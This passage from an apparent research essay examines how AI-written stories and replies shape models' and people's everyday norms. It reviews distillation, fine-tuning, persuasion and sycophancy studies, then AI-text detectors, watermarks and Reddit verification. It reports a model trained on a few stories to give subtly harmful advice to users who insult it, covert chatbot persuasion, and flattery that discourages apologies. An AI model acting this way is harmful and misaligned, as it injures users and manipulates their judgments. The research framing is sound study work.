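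### Values passed from one model to another

Stories from outside the web can also bring AI-written norms into a model. Supervised fine-tuning often uses answers that an older or larger model wrote, because they are cheaper than answers from people. Popular preference datasets also contain AI-written answers, and another model often picks the better one. Anthropic had the replies in its advice dataset rewritten to fit its constitution, but developers who copy answers from another company's model inherit its judgments, which they may not have chosen.

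Sometimes one model passes its judgments to another through text unrelated to those judgments. Liu and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher". They chose pairs of teachers with opposite leanings on party, education or religion. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, which covered common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics. Students then trained on those answers alone. On average, students of the two teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers, for every test set and every kind of student. The effect appeared even in students from other model families, though it was weakest in the Qwen student.

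This is a problem for view two's claim that developers set an assistant's values with material they choose. A developer can read every mathematics answer in a training set, find nothing objectionable, and still pass on a political leaning. The experiment covered only opinions that separate large groups in surveys, so how far the same happens with everyday norms is unknown. For example, if a teacher model excuses guests who arrive late, its student models might learn to excuse them too.

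### Stories and posts about people

Two studies used text closer to what people write and read. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued pretraining four small models on real Twitter posts. One version of each model trained on short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and the other on long posts with none. Both versions then received further instruction training.

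The popular posts did more damage than the unpopular ones. In the most detailed results, for a Llama model, the risk score on one set of harmful requests rose from 61.4 out of 100 before the experiment to 68.0 with unpopular posts and 88.8 with popular ones. Further instruction training only partly reversed the decline in the models' abilities. Scores on a personality questionnaire also changed, but too erratically to mean much. For example, when the researchers sorted posts by quality instead of popularity, the model's psychopathy score was 46.1 with only low-quality posts and 9.3 when a fifth of the posts were good.

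These posts changed the models even though nobody had written them to teach anything. Developers might also use popularity to choose forum posts. But the tests measured willingness to follow harmful instructions, reasoning and memory for long texts, and none covered everyday conduct, such as how to treat a late guest. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of popularity from that of length.

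*Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, is the closest thing to a direct test. Its researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 AI-written stories in which one person asks another for advice about everyday matters, such as planning a trip or making a parenting decision. The advice is good throughout in 5,900 of them. In the other 100, the person asking becomes rude, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

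After this training, a simulated user talked to the model about new subjects and insulted it partway through. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of these conversations, and in none of those where the user stayed polite. In one example, it first gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then told the rude user to bypass it. A version trained only on good advice did something harmful in 0.9% of the conversations with insults. The model had in effect learned from 1.7% of the stories, all of them about people, that it is all right to get back at someone who insults you.

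Stories also changed behavior when they only hinted at a character's attitude. In another set of stories, the adviser gives good help with spreadsheets, but the narration suggests reluctance by describing fingers that pause over the keys. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 66% after stories that hinted at enthusiasm and 43% after neutral ones. The model trained on the enthusiastic stories also became more inclined toward logic puzzles, which none of the stories mentioned.

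In general, the more a character resembled the assistant, the more the model copied it. The researchers gave helpful advisers one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and gave a contrasting type of character another, such as talking about crows. They also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. The model showed the helpful adviser's habit in about 50% of conversations and a dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When the contrasting character was the person asking for help, the figures were about 30% for the adviser's habit and 20% for the other person's.

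On an advice forum, the people who reply resemble an assistant more than the person telling the story does. If the result carries over, replies will influence an assistant's conduct more than the stories will. That is reassuring as long as people write roughly 98% of the longer replies on Reddit. But an AI-written reply, which tends to be polite and sympathetic, could then have more influence than a blunt human one. The stories would still affect what the model expects people to do.

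The model also adopted moral opinions from the characters it resembled. In another experiment, some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today, and a sweatshirt or a cup linked each character to a university. The model's free-form answers favoured future generations 54.8% of the time when the characters linked to elite universities did, and 21.1% of the time when those characters favoured people alive today. The results of a two-option test were less clear. The model chose future-focused charities 16.3% of the time before training and 69.2% of the time after training on a balanced set of stories. Training on stories can evidently change such answers a lot by itself, which is a good reason to compare a model with others trained on similar stories as well as with the original model.

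*Story Imprinting* leaves the main question open. GPT-4.1 was already a finished assistant when it was trained on the stories, and no post-training followed to correct what it had learned. The effect was much weaker when the researchers trained a base model on stories mixed into text resembling pretraining data. They also wrote the habits into the stories on purpose and repeated them many times, while the slant in chatbots' forum posts is accidental and less consistent. Finally, they used only AI-written stories, so the results don't show whether invented or AI-written stories teach different norms from true human ones.

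### A direct test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies who wrote the everyday stories in a model's training text, and whether the stories are true, and then measures the model's norms after post-training. Such an experiment is feasible, but the hard part is getting stories that are known to be true. Researchers could ask several thousand people to keep diaries for a few months and record small conflicts soon after they happen. Diary writers can lie too, but they would have no audience to impress or votes to win.

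From 5,000 of these accounts, the researchers would make the following training sets, matched for subject and length:

| Stories | Replies |
|---|---|
| True accounts in the writers' own words | People |
| The same accounts, reworded by a chatbot | People |
| Stories that people invented | People |
| Stories that chatbots invented | People |
| True accounts in the writers' own words | Chatbots |
| No stories, only unrelated text | None |

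Comparing the true accounts with their reworded versions would isolate the effect of AI wording. Comparing the two kinds of invented story would show whether those written by chatbots distort a model's conduct more than those written by human hoaxers. The chatbot replies would show the effect of pairing a genuine story with a chatbot's judgment. Without the set of unrelated text, the researchers couldn't tell whether personal stories had any lasting effect.

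With ten replies to each story, at the average lengths on r/AmItheAsshole, each set would contain about six million tokens, slightly more than the animal-compassion documents. The researchers would mix each set into a billion tokens of ordinary text from before ChatGPT, continue pretraining a base model on each mixture, and then apply the same post-training to every version. They should test each model before and after post-training, because view two predicts a difference that exists before and disappears afterward.

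The tests would need to measure what a model knows about people separately from how it behaves. For accounts held back from training, each model would estimate how often the late guest apologized, or how often the father with the worse seat became insulting, and the diaries would supply the true rates. It would also predict how a new group of people judged each case. Simulated users would then describe the same situations in conversation and ask for advice, without using any of the forum's labels. If a model did worse on the first two tests but no worse on the last, that would mean invented stories had damaged its understanding of people but not its own behaviour.

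Rare customs need a separate check, because an average across all customs would hide the effect of stories about them. The researchers could make up a small community with its own wedding etiquette. In every run, a handful of human-written stories would show that guests give offence by bringing a gift. The chatbot stories would agree in half of the runs and show the gift as welcome in the other half. If the models' answers followed the chatbot stories even after post-training, that would suggest that a few invented stories could override a custom that people had described correctly.

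The effects on common norms may be small. With 13% of replies AI-written, the pessimistic calculation for r/AmItheAsshole gave a fall of only 2.3 points in the rate of blame. Suppose that identical training runs differ from one another by a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess. With k runs for each training set, the standard error of the difference between two sets is

2 · √(2/k),

or 1 point with eight runs. That is just enough to detect a shift of 2.3 points, while a single run per set, as in most of the studies so far, would miss it. It would make sense to start with the pure sets in the table, where any effect should be largest. If a model trained only on invented stories ends up no different from one trained on true ones, a 13% mixture is hardly worth testing.

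The cost is moderate. Tice and colleagues' models each took about 20,000 hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 36 hours per billion tokens. Eight runs for each of six sets, each run with a billion tokens of continued pretraining and four billion of fine-tuning, would take about 8,700 hours in total. The 200,000 human replies would probably cost more than the computing.

A result from small models wouldn't settle what happens in the largest ones, whose post-training is far more extensive. A developer with a large model could repeat only the most informative comparison, between a version trained on true accounts and one trained on chatbot inventions, and ask both about manners that its own guidelines don't mention. If the two versions still gave different advice, view two's first premise would be false for the norms it most needs to cover. If they gave the same advice but differed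 in how they expected people to behave, developers would have more reason to worry about the assistant's knowledge of human manners than about how it behaves itself.

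## Whether AI advice is changing people's own norms

An experiment with diaries and human judges would treat people's own accounts and opinions as the standard. That works only if their norms don't already come from a chatbot. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot whether to apologize to her sister may later repeat its advice, in her own words, to a stranger on a forum.

It matters whether she took from the chatbot only a turn of phrase or a judgment she accepted without much thought, or whether she took a reason she would still find convincing after thinking it over.

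### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can be used to change people's moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults, recruited through advertisements at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. In another, a player passes the ball only to close friends.

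After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. For four of the cases, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Forty-seven participants rated all the cases once more about two weeks later.

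| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants hadn't noticed the persuasion. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less consistently.

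The immediate shift is fairly good evidence of influence, but the evidence that it lasted and even grew is weaker. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, this drift looks just like persuasion. To check for it, the researchers split the harmless conversations by first rating. High ratings in that group hadn't moved after five minutes but had fallen two weeks later. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so part of the difference between the groups had disappeared.

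The design also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes, because the comparison group talked about something else. Unlike ordinary assistants, the chatbot was secretly instructed to change users' minds about the case.

### Flattery and apologies

Ordinary assistants tend to side with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from r/AmItheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

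People who received approval were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% for the imagined dilemmas and 10% for the real quarrels. They were also surer that they had been right, by 62%, 43% and 25% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

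In one of the experiments, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it affected them just as much. Labeling chatbot advice as AI-written may therefore do little to protect readers from its influence.

These percentages compare approval with disapproval. There was no neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

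The experiments also measured how people saw a single quarrel, not their norms. A man can become surer that he did nothing wrong by missing his sister's birthday dinner and still believe that people who miss such dinners without a good excuse should apologize. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they are more likely to distort the stories people tell than the norms they hold. If he later posts about the dinner, he may leave out his sister's side, and readers will give sincere judgments of a one-sided account.

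People seem to act on AI advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

Handing over moral judgment altogether looks much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In fewer than one in a thousand, the user systematically left moral judgments to Claude. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, but that figure also includes the risk of false beliefs and of actions that go against the user's values.

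Sharma and colleagues found some people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"), but no clear case of a user making a moral judgment against their own values. That is only mildly reassuring, because they looked for signs such as regret, which someone who adopts a chatbot's opinion and is happy with it wouldn't show.

### Borrowed words

The evidence that AI changes how people write is stronger. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused, and could accept one by pressing a key.

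The suggestions made the Indians write more like the Americans. They changed some of the things people chose to write about and led Indians to describe their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. For a little-known custom, such a description could matter more than a chatbot's invented story, because the writer belongs to the community and readers have good reason to trust the account. The experiment compared the essays and didn't test whether anyone celebrated a festival differently afterward.

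Someone can also approve a text that misstates their opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. A model then wrote a version from their notes, their paragraph or just a number showing how much they agreed. Participants could edit this version until it expressed their view. They changed it 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which was which thought the AI versions came from people who were more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme (by 4.5 points) and less angry.

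Most of these writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up experiment, warning people that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Models from three companies shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure. If forum users polish their verdicts with AI, a hesitant "you were probably a bit rude" could enter the training data as a firmer judgment than the writer held.

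Words that chatbots use unusually often have also become more common in speech, where pasting can't explain the increase. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts. They estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT by tracking words that had followed the same trend but that ChatGPT doesn't overuse. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, after people had begun to recognize the word as a sign of AI and newer models had started using it less, while the use of "boast" and "meticulous" remained elevated.

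*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a more selective change in unscripted speech, with no significant rise in "delve", and concluded that the cause couldn't be settled. AI may have amplified trends already under way. But Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When they described new pictures a few minutes later, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed the pattern.

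Saying "meticulous" more often doesn't change a person's manners. The decline of "delve" is more relevant to norms, because it suggests that people can turn against an AI habit once they notice it. But they would probably find it much harder to notice that they had become slightly more forgiving of late guests.

### Borrowed judgments and good reasons

Accepting a chatbot's wording can also change the writer's mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side. In a later survey, the answers of those who had used the assistant shifted toward that side. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in two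 further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons.

People in these studies might have been weighing the assistant's arguments. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday choices between helping oneself and helping others to try to separate persuasion by reasons from deference, which is accepting a view because of who or what stated it. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than the same recommendation with no reasons. Absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive, so people apparently paid enough attention to reject nonsense. The chatbot's earlier performance made no difference, and people were as willing to follow an AI as a human philosopher, though they trusted the philosopher more.

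This suggests that people often adopt the judgment itself. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a recommendation to give your partner the last slice of pizza, even without an explanation, may remind you of good reasons to do it. In a better test, researchers would return to participants a month later, present the strongest objection, and see who still held the view and could defend it.

Discussion with other people may limit the effect. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 students discussed in groups of three how a self-driving car should weigh the lives of passengers and pedestrians. In some groups, one member was secretly an AI. The AI changed how the students argued, but their final choices depended mainly on their initial positions.

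### When a changed norm is contamination

Printing, broadcasting, the internet and advice forums have all changed how people thought they should behave. On one view, a norm is a shared expectation wherever it came from, and a model should learn the norms people hold now. If most people come to accept condolence notes written by a chatbot, an assistant that warns users against sending one would be out of date. A collection of text that stops in 2022 would exclude AI's influence, but also every other change in norms since then.

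That is a good argument about describing people, but developers also need human text to correct their models. If a chatbot is too ready to excuse late guests, training the next model on stories by annoyed hosts will make it less lenient. Hosts who have adopted the chatbot's opinion won't provide that correction, even though they report their own feelings accurately.

| What the writer took from a chatbot | Does the text show what the writer thinks? | Can it correct a model's bias? |
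|---|---|---|
| Wording | Usually, but polishing can make a view sound firmer or more extreme | Yes, if the view survives the polishing |
| A judgment, without much thought | Yes | No, because it repeats the model |
| A reason the writer accepts on reflection | Yes | Partly, because the writer has checked it against experience |

The record of people's norms becomes false only when AI wording misstates the writer's view. When people adopt an AI's judgment as their own, the record stays accurate, but it looks as if more people reached that conclusion independently. If people would defend a change in their norms on reflection, it is no more contamination than a change brought about by reading a good novel.

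The worry that a few systems will push everyone the same way applies mainly to judgments people borrow from AI. This concentration isn't new. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting, in which a few sources reached very large audiences. But unlike broadcasts, new chatbots can be trained on text by people who repeat what earlier chatbots told them. Chatbot advice is also private. Others can object to a bad verdict on a forum, while a user who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may hear no other opinion. Competition between companies won't necessarily help if their models lean the same way, as they did in the writing experiment.

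### From the laboratory to a population

The effects of AI advice on individuals don't simply add up to its effect on a population. A chatbot that makes strict people more lenient and lenient people stricter, as in Hong Kong, can leave the average unchanged while making people's views more alike. Flattery pushes the two sides of a quarrel apart, since each can ask a chatbot and be told the other was wrong. This could make apologies rarer without changing most people's views of any particular kind of conduct.

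The change in the average may also be small. Suppose people take a fifth of their quarrels to a chatbot instead of a friend, and the chatbot approves in half of those cases where the friend would have criticized. For real quarrels, the gap in willingness to make amends was 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. Average willingness would then fall by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.05 points.

How far later models drift depends on how many people still judge for themselves. Suppose AI writes 2% of the replies on a forum and a tenth of the human writers repeat a chatbot's judgment. Independent judgments then make up 0.98 × 0.9, or 88%, of the replies. If each model adds a constant bias of two points, as in the earlier calculation of drift under repeated training, the final shift is 0.27 points, compared with 0.04 if no human writers repeated a chatbot. If half of them did, the shift would be about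 two points.

This assumes that the independent people never change. If everyone moves slightly toward the chatbot instead, nothing holds the norm in place. Let b be the amount by which each model departs from its training text, and c the fraction of that gap that people close before the next model learns from them. Even if people write every word, their norm then moves by

c · b

with each generation of models. With b at two points and c at 10%, that is 0.2 points per generation, or two points after ten. The movement would be hard to see from one year to the next, and it would stop only if the bias shrank or people began to resist it.

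The real influence of AI advice could be weaker, because people also listen to their families and may tire of a chatbot's opinions. It could also reach people who never ask a chatbot, since they still talk to people who do.

### What long-run surveys could show

None of these experiments followed anyone for more than a few weeks after the conversation, and a slow change in norms would take years to appear. The best evidence would come from a survey that had asked the same questions about everyday conduct since before ChatGPT's release. Interviewers would need to ask the questions in person, because people who answer online can consult a chatbot.

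The method Yakura and colleagues used for words would also work for norms. Researchers could pick some questions on which chatbots and people disagreed in 2022, such as whether a guest who arrives an hour late owes an apology, and others on which they agreed. If AI is one of the causes, people's opinions should move toward the chatbots' answers on the disputed questions and hardly move on the rest. A change that began well before 2022 would suggest another cause.

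The survey would need about 14,000 people in each of two years to reliably detect a fall of 0.05 points in the average answer on a seven-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5, which is a guess. The main effect could also be something averages don't show, so the researchers should check whether answers become less varied and whether Indians' and Americans' answers become more similar.

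Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't can mislead, because users tend to be younger and may already have had different norms. Following the same people from before they started using chatbots would help, as would giving free subscriptions to a random selection of them. Even then, users may pass their new opinions on to friends who don't use chatbots, so the difference between the groups would understate the real effect. Researchers could avoid this by offering subscriptions to everyone in some randomly chosen towns, then comparing all the residents of those towns, including those who never signed up, with the residents of other towns.

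## Filtering training data by origin

Provenance filtering means choosing training text by who or what wrote it, and when. It can keep chatbots' stories out of a collection, but it can't remove opinions that people took from a chatbot and wrote down themselves. The methods differ mainly in what evidence of origin they use and how much human writing they discard.

### Only text from before ChatGPT

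The simplest filter is a cutoff date, since few people used a language model to write posts before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* includes a good check on how clean the older text is. Pangram 4, a detector from July 2026, flagged two of 20,100 pages from older web crawls as AI-written.

The filter should date a page by when it was archived, not by the date it displays, because a Reddit user can have a chatbot rewrite a post from 2019. A page in a 2021 crawl existed in that form in 2021. Common Crawl's old snapshots are public, so this filter costs almost nothing to apply. It does not remove human hoaxes, such as Madison's invented letters to Slate.

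The main drawback is that the record of norms stops in 2022 and becomes more outdated each year. It contains no arguments about sending an AI note-taker to a meeting in your place or reading a wedding toast that a chatbot wrote.

In the pessimistic estimate for r/AmItheAsshole, AI verdicts lower the overall rate of blame by 2.3 percentage points. As a rough guide, if people's own rate of blame for some kind of conduct has changed by more than that since 2022, or about 0.6 points a year, text from before ChatGPT gives a worse estimate of the current rate than recent text with all the AI verdicts left in. If a filter removed 90% of the AI verdicts from the recent text, a change of only 0.3 points since 2022 would make the older text worse.

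So a strict cutoff makes the most sense for norms that hardly change, and for rare customs about which chatbots may have written most of the recent text. For everything else, a developer would also want newer text and a way to clean it.

### What a detector leaves behind

With the same symbols as before (s for the AI-written share, r for recall and f for the false positive rate), deleting every flagged post leaves an AI-written share of

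s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − f)].

Take one million long Reddit posts, of which AI wrote 130,000 and people wrote 870,000.

| Recall | False positive rate | AI posts left | AI share of what is left | Human posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 13,000 | 1.5% | 87 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 65,000 | 7.0% | 87 |
| 90% | 1% | 13,000 | 1.5% | 8,700 |

The 13% share comes from Pangram's scan of what its users read. The false positive rate of 0.01% is the company's own claim. Both recall figures and the 1% rate are assumptions.

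The claimed false positive rate of 0.01% looks reasonable. Two flags in 20,100 old web pages is about one in 10,000, though with so few errors the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Pangram's model card gives a lower rate of one in 24,000, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*. Smaller tests can't confirm rates this low. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, and neither made a mistake. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would still have a 13% chance of passing that test.

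Cheaper detectors can wrongly flag far more human text. An open detector in the study of web pages flagged 1,593 of the same 20,100 pages, or about 8%. At that rate, a developer would lose roughly 69,000 of the 870,000 human posts. Pangram 4 charges by the word, so the researchers ran it on only a sample of their older pages. A developer with trillions of words to check would face a much larger bill.

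Recall is harder to estimate because AI-written text keeps changing. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its detector, it admitted that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. A filter is therefore likely to miss the most AI text in the newest posts, which are the ones a developer needs for current norms. Recall also depends on language. In a set of non-English examples, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI text and the open detector caught 36%. At 71% recall, about 4% of the posts left after filtering would be AI-written.

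Developers can tolerate more false positives than teachers can. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) argues that falsely accusing a human writer is far worse than missing some AI text. That is true of a student's essay, but nobody is punished when a training filter drops a post. Losing 8,700 of 870,000 posts would hardly affect what a model learns about late guests, so a developer might sensibly choose a stricter setting that catches more AI text but wrongly deletes 1% of human posts.

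That reasoning fails if the deleted posts come mostly from one kind of writer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested a free detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other users' posts. The gap is small, the detector was built to identify text from GPT-2, a much older model, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written. But developers should still check whose posts a filter deletes, as well as how many it deletes.

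Even a mediocre detector helps a lot with rare customs. In the hypothetical collection of wedding stories from a small religious community, only 48% of all the stories treat a gift as a mistake, compared with 90% of the human-written ones. Filtering with a detector that has 50% recall raises the overall share to 60%, and 90% recall raises it to 81%.

All this applies to stories more than to verdicts, many of which are too short for a detector to check.

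### True stories that a chatbot edited

A detector is designed to identify AI-written posts, not false ones, so a filter may delete true accounts that a chatbot tidied and keep hoaxes that people wrote themselves. Suppose, as a guess, that half of the 130,000 AI-written posts are true and a tenth of the 870,000 human-written posts are invented. Invented stories then make up 15.2% of the million posts. A detector with 90% recall removes 58,500 invented stories and 58,500 true ones, which leaves the invented share at 10.6%. People wrote nearly all of the remaining invented stories, so improving the detector would not remove them.

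There is also no agreed point at which an edited text becomes AI-written. The benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text* count any human text edited by a language model as AI-written, however light the edit. In one of these benchmarks, the lightest level of editing changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a certain threshold.

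Setting the filter to catch edited text also removes more human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT, when any flag was almost certainly wrong. Pangram and GPTZero very rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as well raised Pangram's error rate sharply. Counting both mixed labels and less confident results raised GPTZero's error rate tenfold.

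Language models used as detectors also have trouble identifying text that AI has gradually rewritten. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) starts with human texts and has AI rewrite more of each one over eight steps. On news articles, the accuracy of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model fell from 92% on the untouched text to 27% on the last version. On scientific abstracts, it rose from 53% to 72%. Commercial detectors may do better, but such large differences between kinds of text are a reason to test a filter on personal stories before using it on them.

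A developer who wants a model to learn about conduct might do best to keep stories that a chatbot has lightly edited, since the chatbot changed the wording but probably not the events. The same stories are less reliable for learning how people phrase an apology or how firmly they judge one another, so one filter can't serve both purposes.

### Scoring a whole collection

Most pretraining pipelines remove near-duplicates and low-quality pages but don't test for AI text, so a fluent AI-written story gets through. When Hugging Face built FineWeb, a large open collection of web text, in 2024, its researchers counted phrases typical of chatbots and found that they became much more common after ChatGPT's release. Small models trained on the newer pages did no worse on standard tests, which did not cover social norms, so the researchers kept the pages.

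Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring whole collections instead of single posts. A short reply gives a detector little to work with, but slight differences can add up over thousands of replies. Their software measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences thin out from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Models tend to disagree less about AI text. Call these three measurements f, and let μ and Σ be their average and covariance in a reference sample of human text from before chatbots. The score is

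s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

the distance between the collection and the reference sample, adjusted for how much human text normally varies.

The tests so far are tiny. The main one used 36 collections of 20 documents each, with a handful of ordinary sentences as the human text and repetitive templates the researchers wrote as the AI text. The score ranked the collections by contamination almost correctly (rank correlation 0.93), but vocabulary alone ranked them better (0.97). Real chatbots don't repeat themselves so obviously, so we can infer little from either result about how well these methods would work on forum posts.

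Myakala and colleagues' most useful result is that their filter flagged too much clean text when they set its threshold with the same few documents that defined "normal". The threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean text, but it flagged 21% of legal, medical and encyclopedic text. When they set it with a separate sample of clean text, it flagged between 4% and 7% of every kind of clean text.

They also tried deleting the suspicious documents. They hid eight made-up facts in a small collection that was 70% contaminated, removed the highest-scoring documents first, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. The model's recall of the facts stayed the same until they had removed 60% of the collection. At 75%, the software was deleting documents that contained the facts, and recall fell by 25 percentage points. The contamination hadn't harmed recall, so the experiment shows the danger of deleting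 too much but not any benefit of deleting the right amount.

A developer could use this approach to compare each month of r/relationship_advice with the same forum in 2021. But a rising score wouldn't prove that chatbots were responsible, because a forum also changes when it gains new members or adopts new rules. The method also needs old human text as a reference, which a forum founded in 2024 doesn't have.

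### Watermarks and signed records

A company can mark its chatbot's text as the chatbot writes it. In the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token randomly divide the vocabulary before each new token, and the model slightly favours one part. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If the parts are equal, about half of the tokens in a human text of T tokens will be favoured ones. For a text with g of them, the strength of the evidence is

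z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

Suppose, for illustration, that the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 70%. A 500-token story, about the average length on r/AmItheAsshole, would typically have a z-score of 8.9, and a 75-token reply about 3.5. Human text exceeds a threshold of 4 about three times in 100,000. At that threshold, the test would detect practically every marked story but miss about seven in ten marked replies.

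Testing for watermarks is fairer to people with unusual writing styles than ordinary AI detection, because it looks for a pattern set by a secret key, which has no connection with a person's style. But this works only on text from companies that add watermarks and let others test for them. Anyone can run an open model without a watermark, and paraphrasing weakens the watermark in a text. A developer who relied on watermarks alone would remove the output of the most cooperative companies but leave other AI-written text in the training data.

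Instead of marking text as artificial, software can attach a signed record of who made a document and how. The cryptographic signature reveals any later change. Some cameras already do this for photographs. It works less well for forum posts, because copying a paragraph into a comment box does not copy the record. A signature also identifies the person or device that signed a text, not who composed it, so someone could type out a chatbot's story and sign it.

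A text editor that recorded every pause and deletion would give better evidence that a person wrote a post, but few people would accept being recorded this way while describing their marriage to strangers. Almost nobody signs forum posts now, so a filter that kept only signed posts would discard nearly all human-written ones.

### Proof that a person runs the account

In March 2026, Reddit started asking suspicious accounts to prove that a human was behind them. One accepted proof is a passkey, a login credential that the owner unlocks on a phone or computer. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as saying that a passkey shows "a human probably did something". Reddit is also looking at outside services that use biometric scans to confirm that a person is unique, and it treats government ID as a last resort. It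 also announced an "[App]" label for permitted bots, which developers can use to exclude those bots' posts from training data.

Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports figures that Reddit added in July for its automated systems, which each day block 23 million views of spam, catch about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancel close to two million fake votes. The cancelled votes matter for training data because developers may use scores to choose posts. The posts and comments caught are only about 0.2% of the roughly 12 million that people and bots submit each day.

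Reddit says users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget reports that the comparison is with the previous quarter, but The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that it is with a year earlier. The figure covers only spam that Reddit recognized. The Star also reports that volunteer moderators made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025, so the filter still depends heavily on them.

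Marketers have already adapted. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company tries to get brands mentioned in chatbots' answers, told the paper that Reddit had taken down some of the company's posts but that the company keeps publishing new ones. Some of its customers have created forums that they moderate themselves. Filtering by account age wouldn't help much either, since Novaknown found accounts registered in 2022 on sale for about 56 cents.

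Even a perfect check would confirm only that a person runs the account. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed, because a researcher ran each one. A user who pastes in a chatbot's story about a wedding would pass too.

### When readers accuse one another

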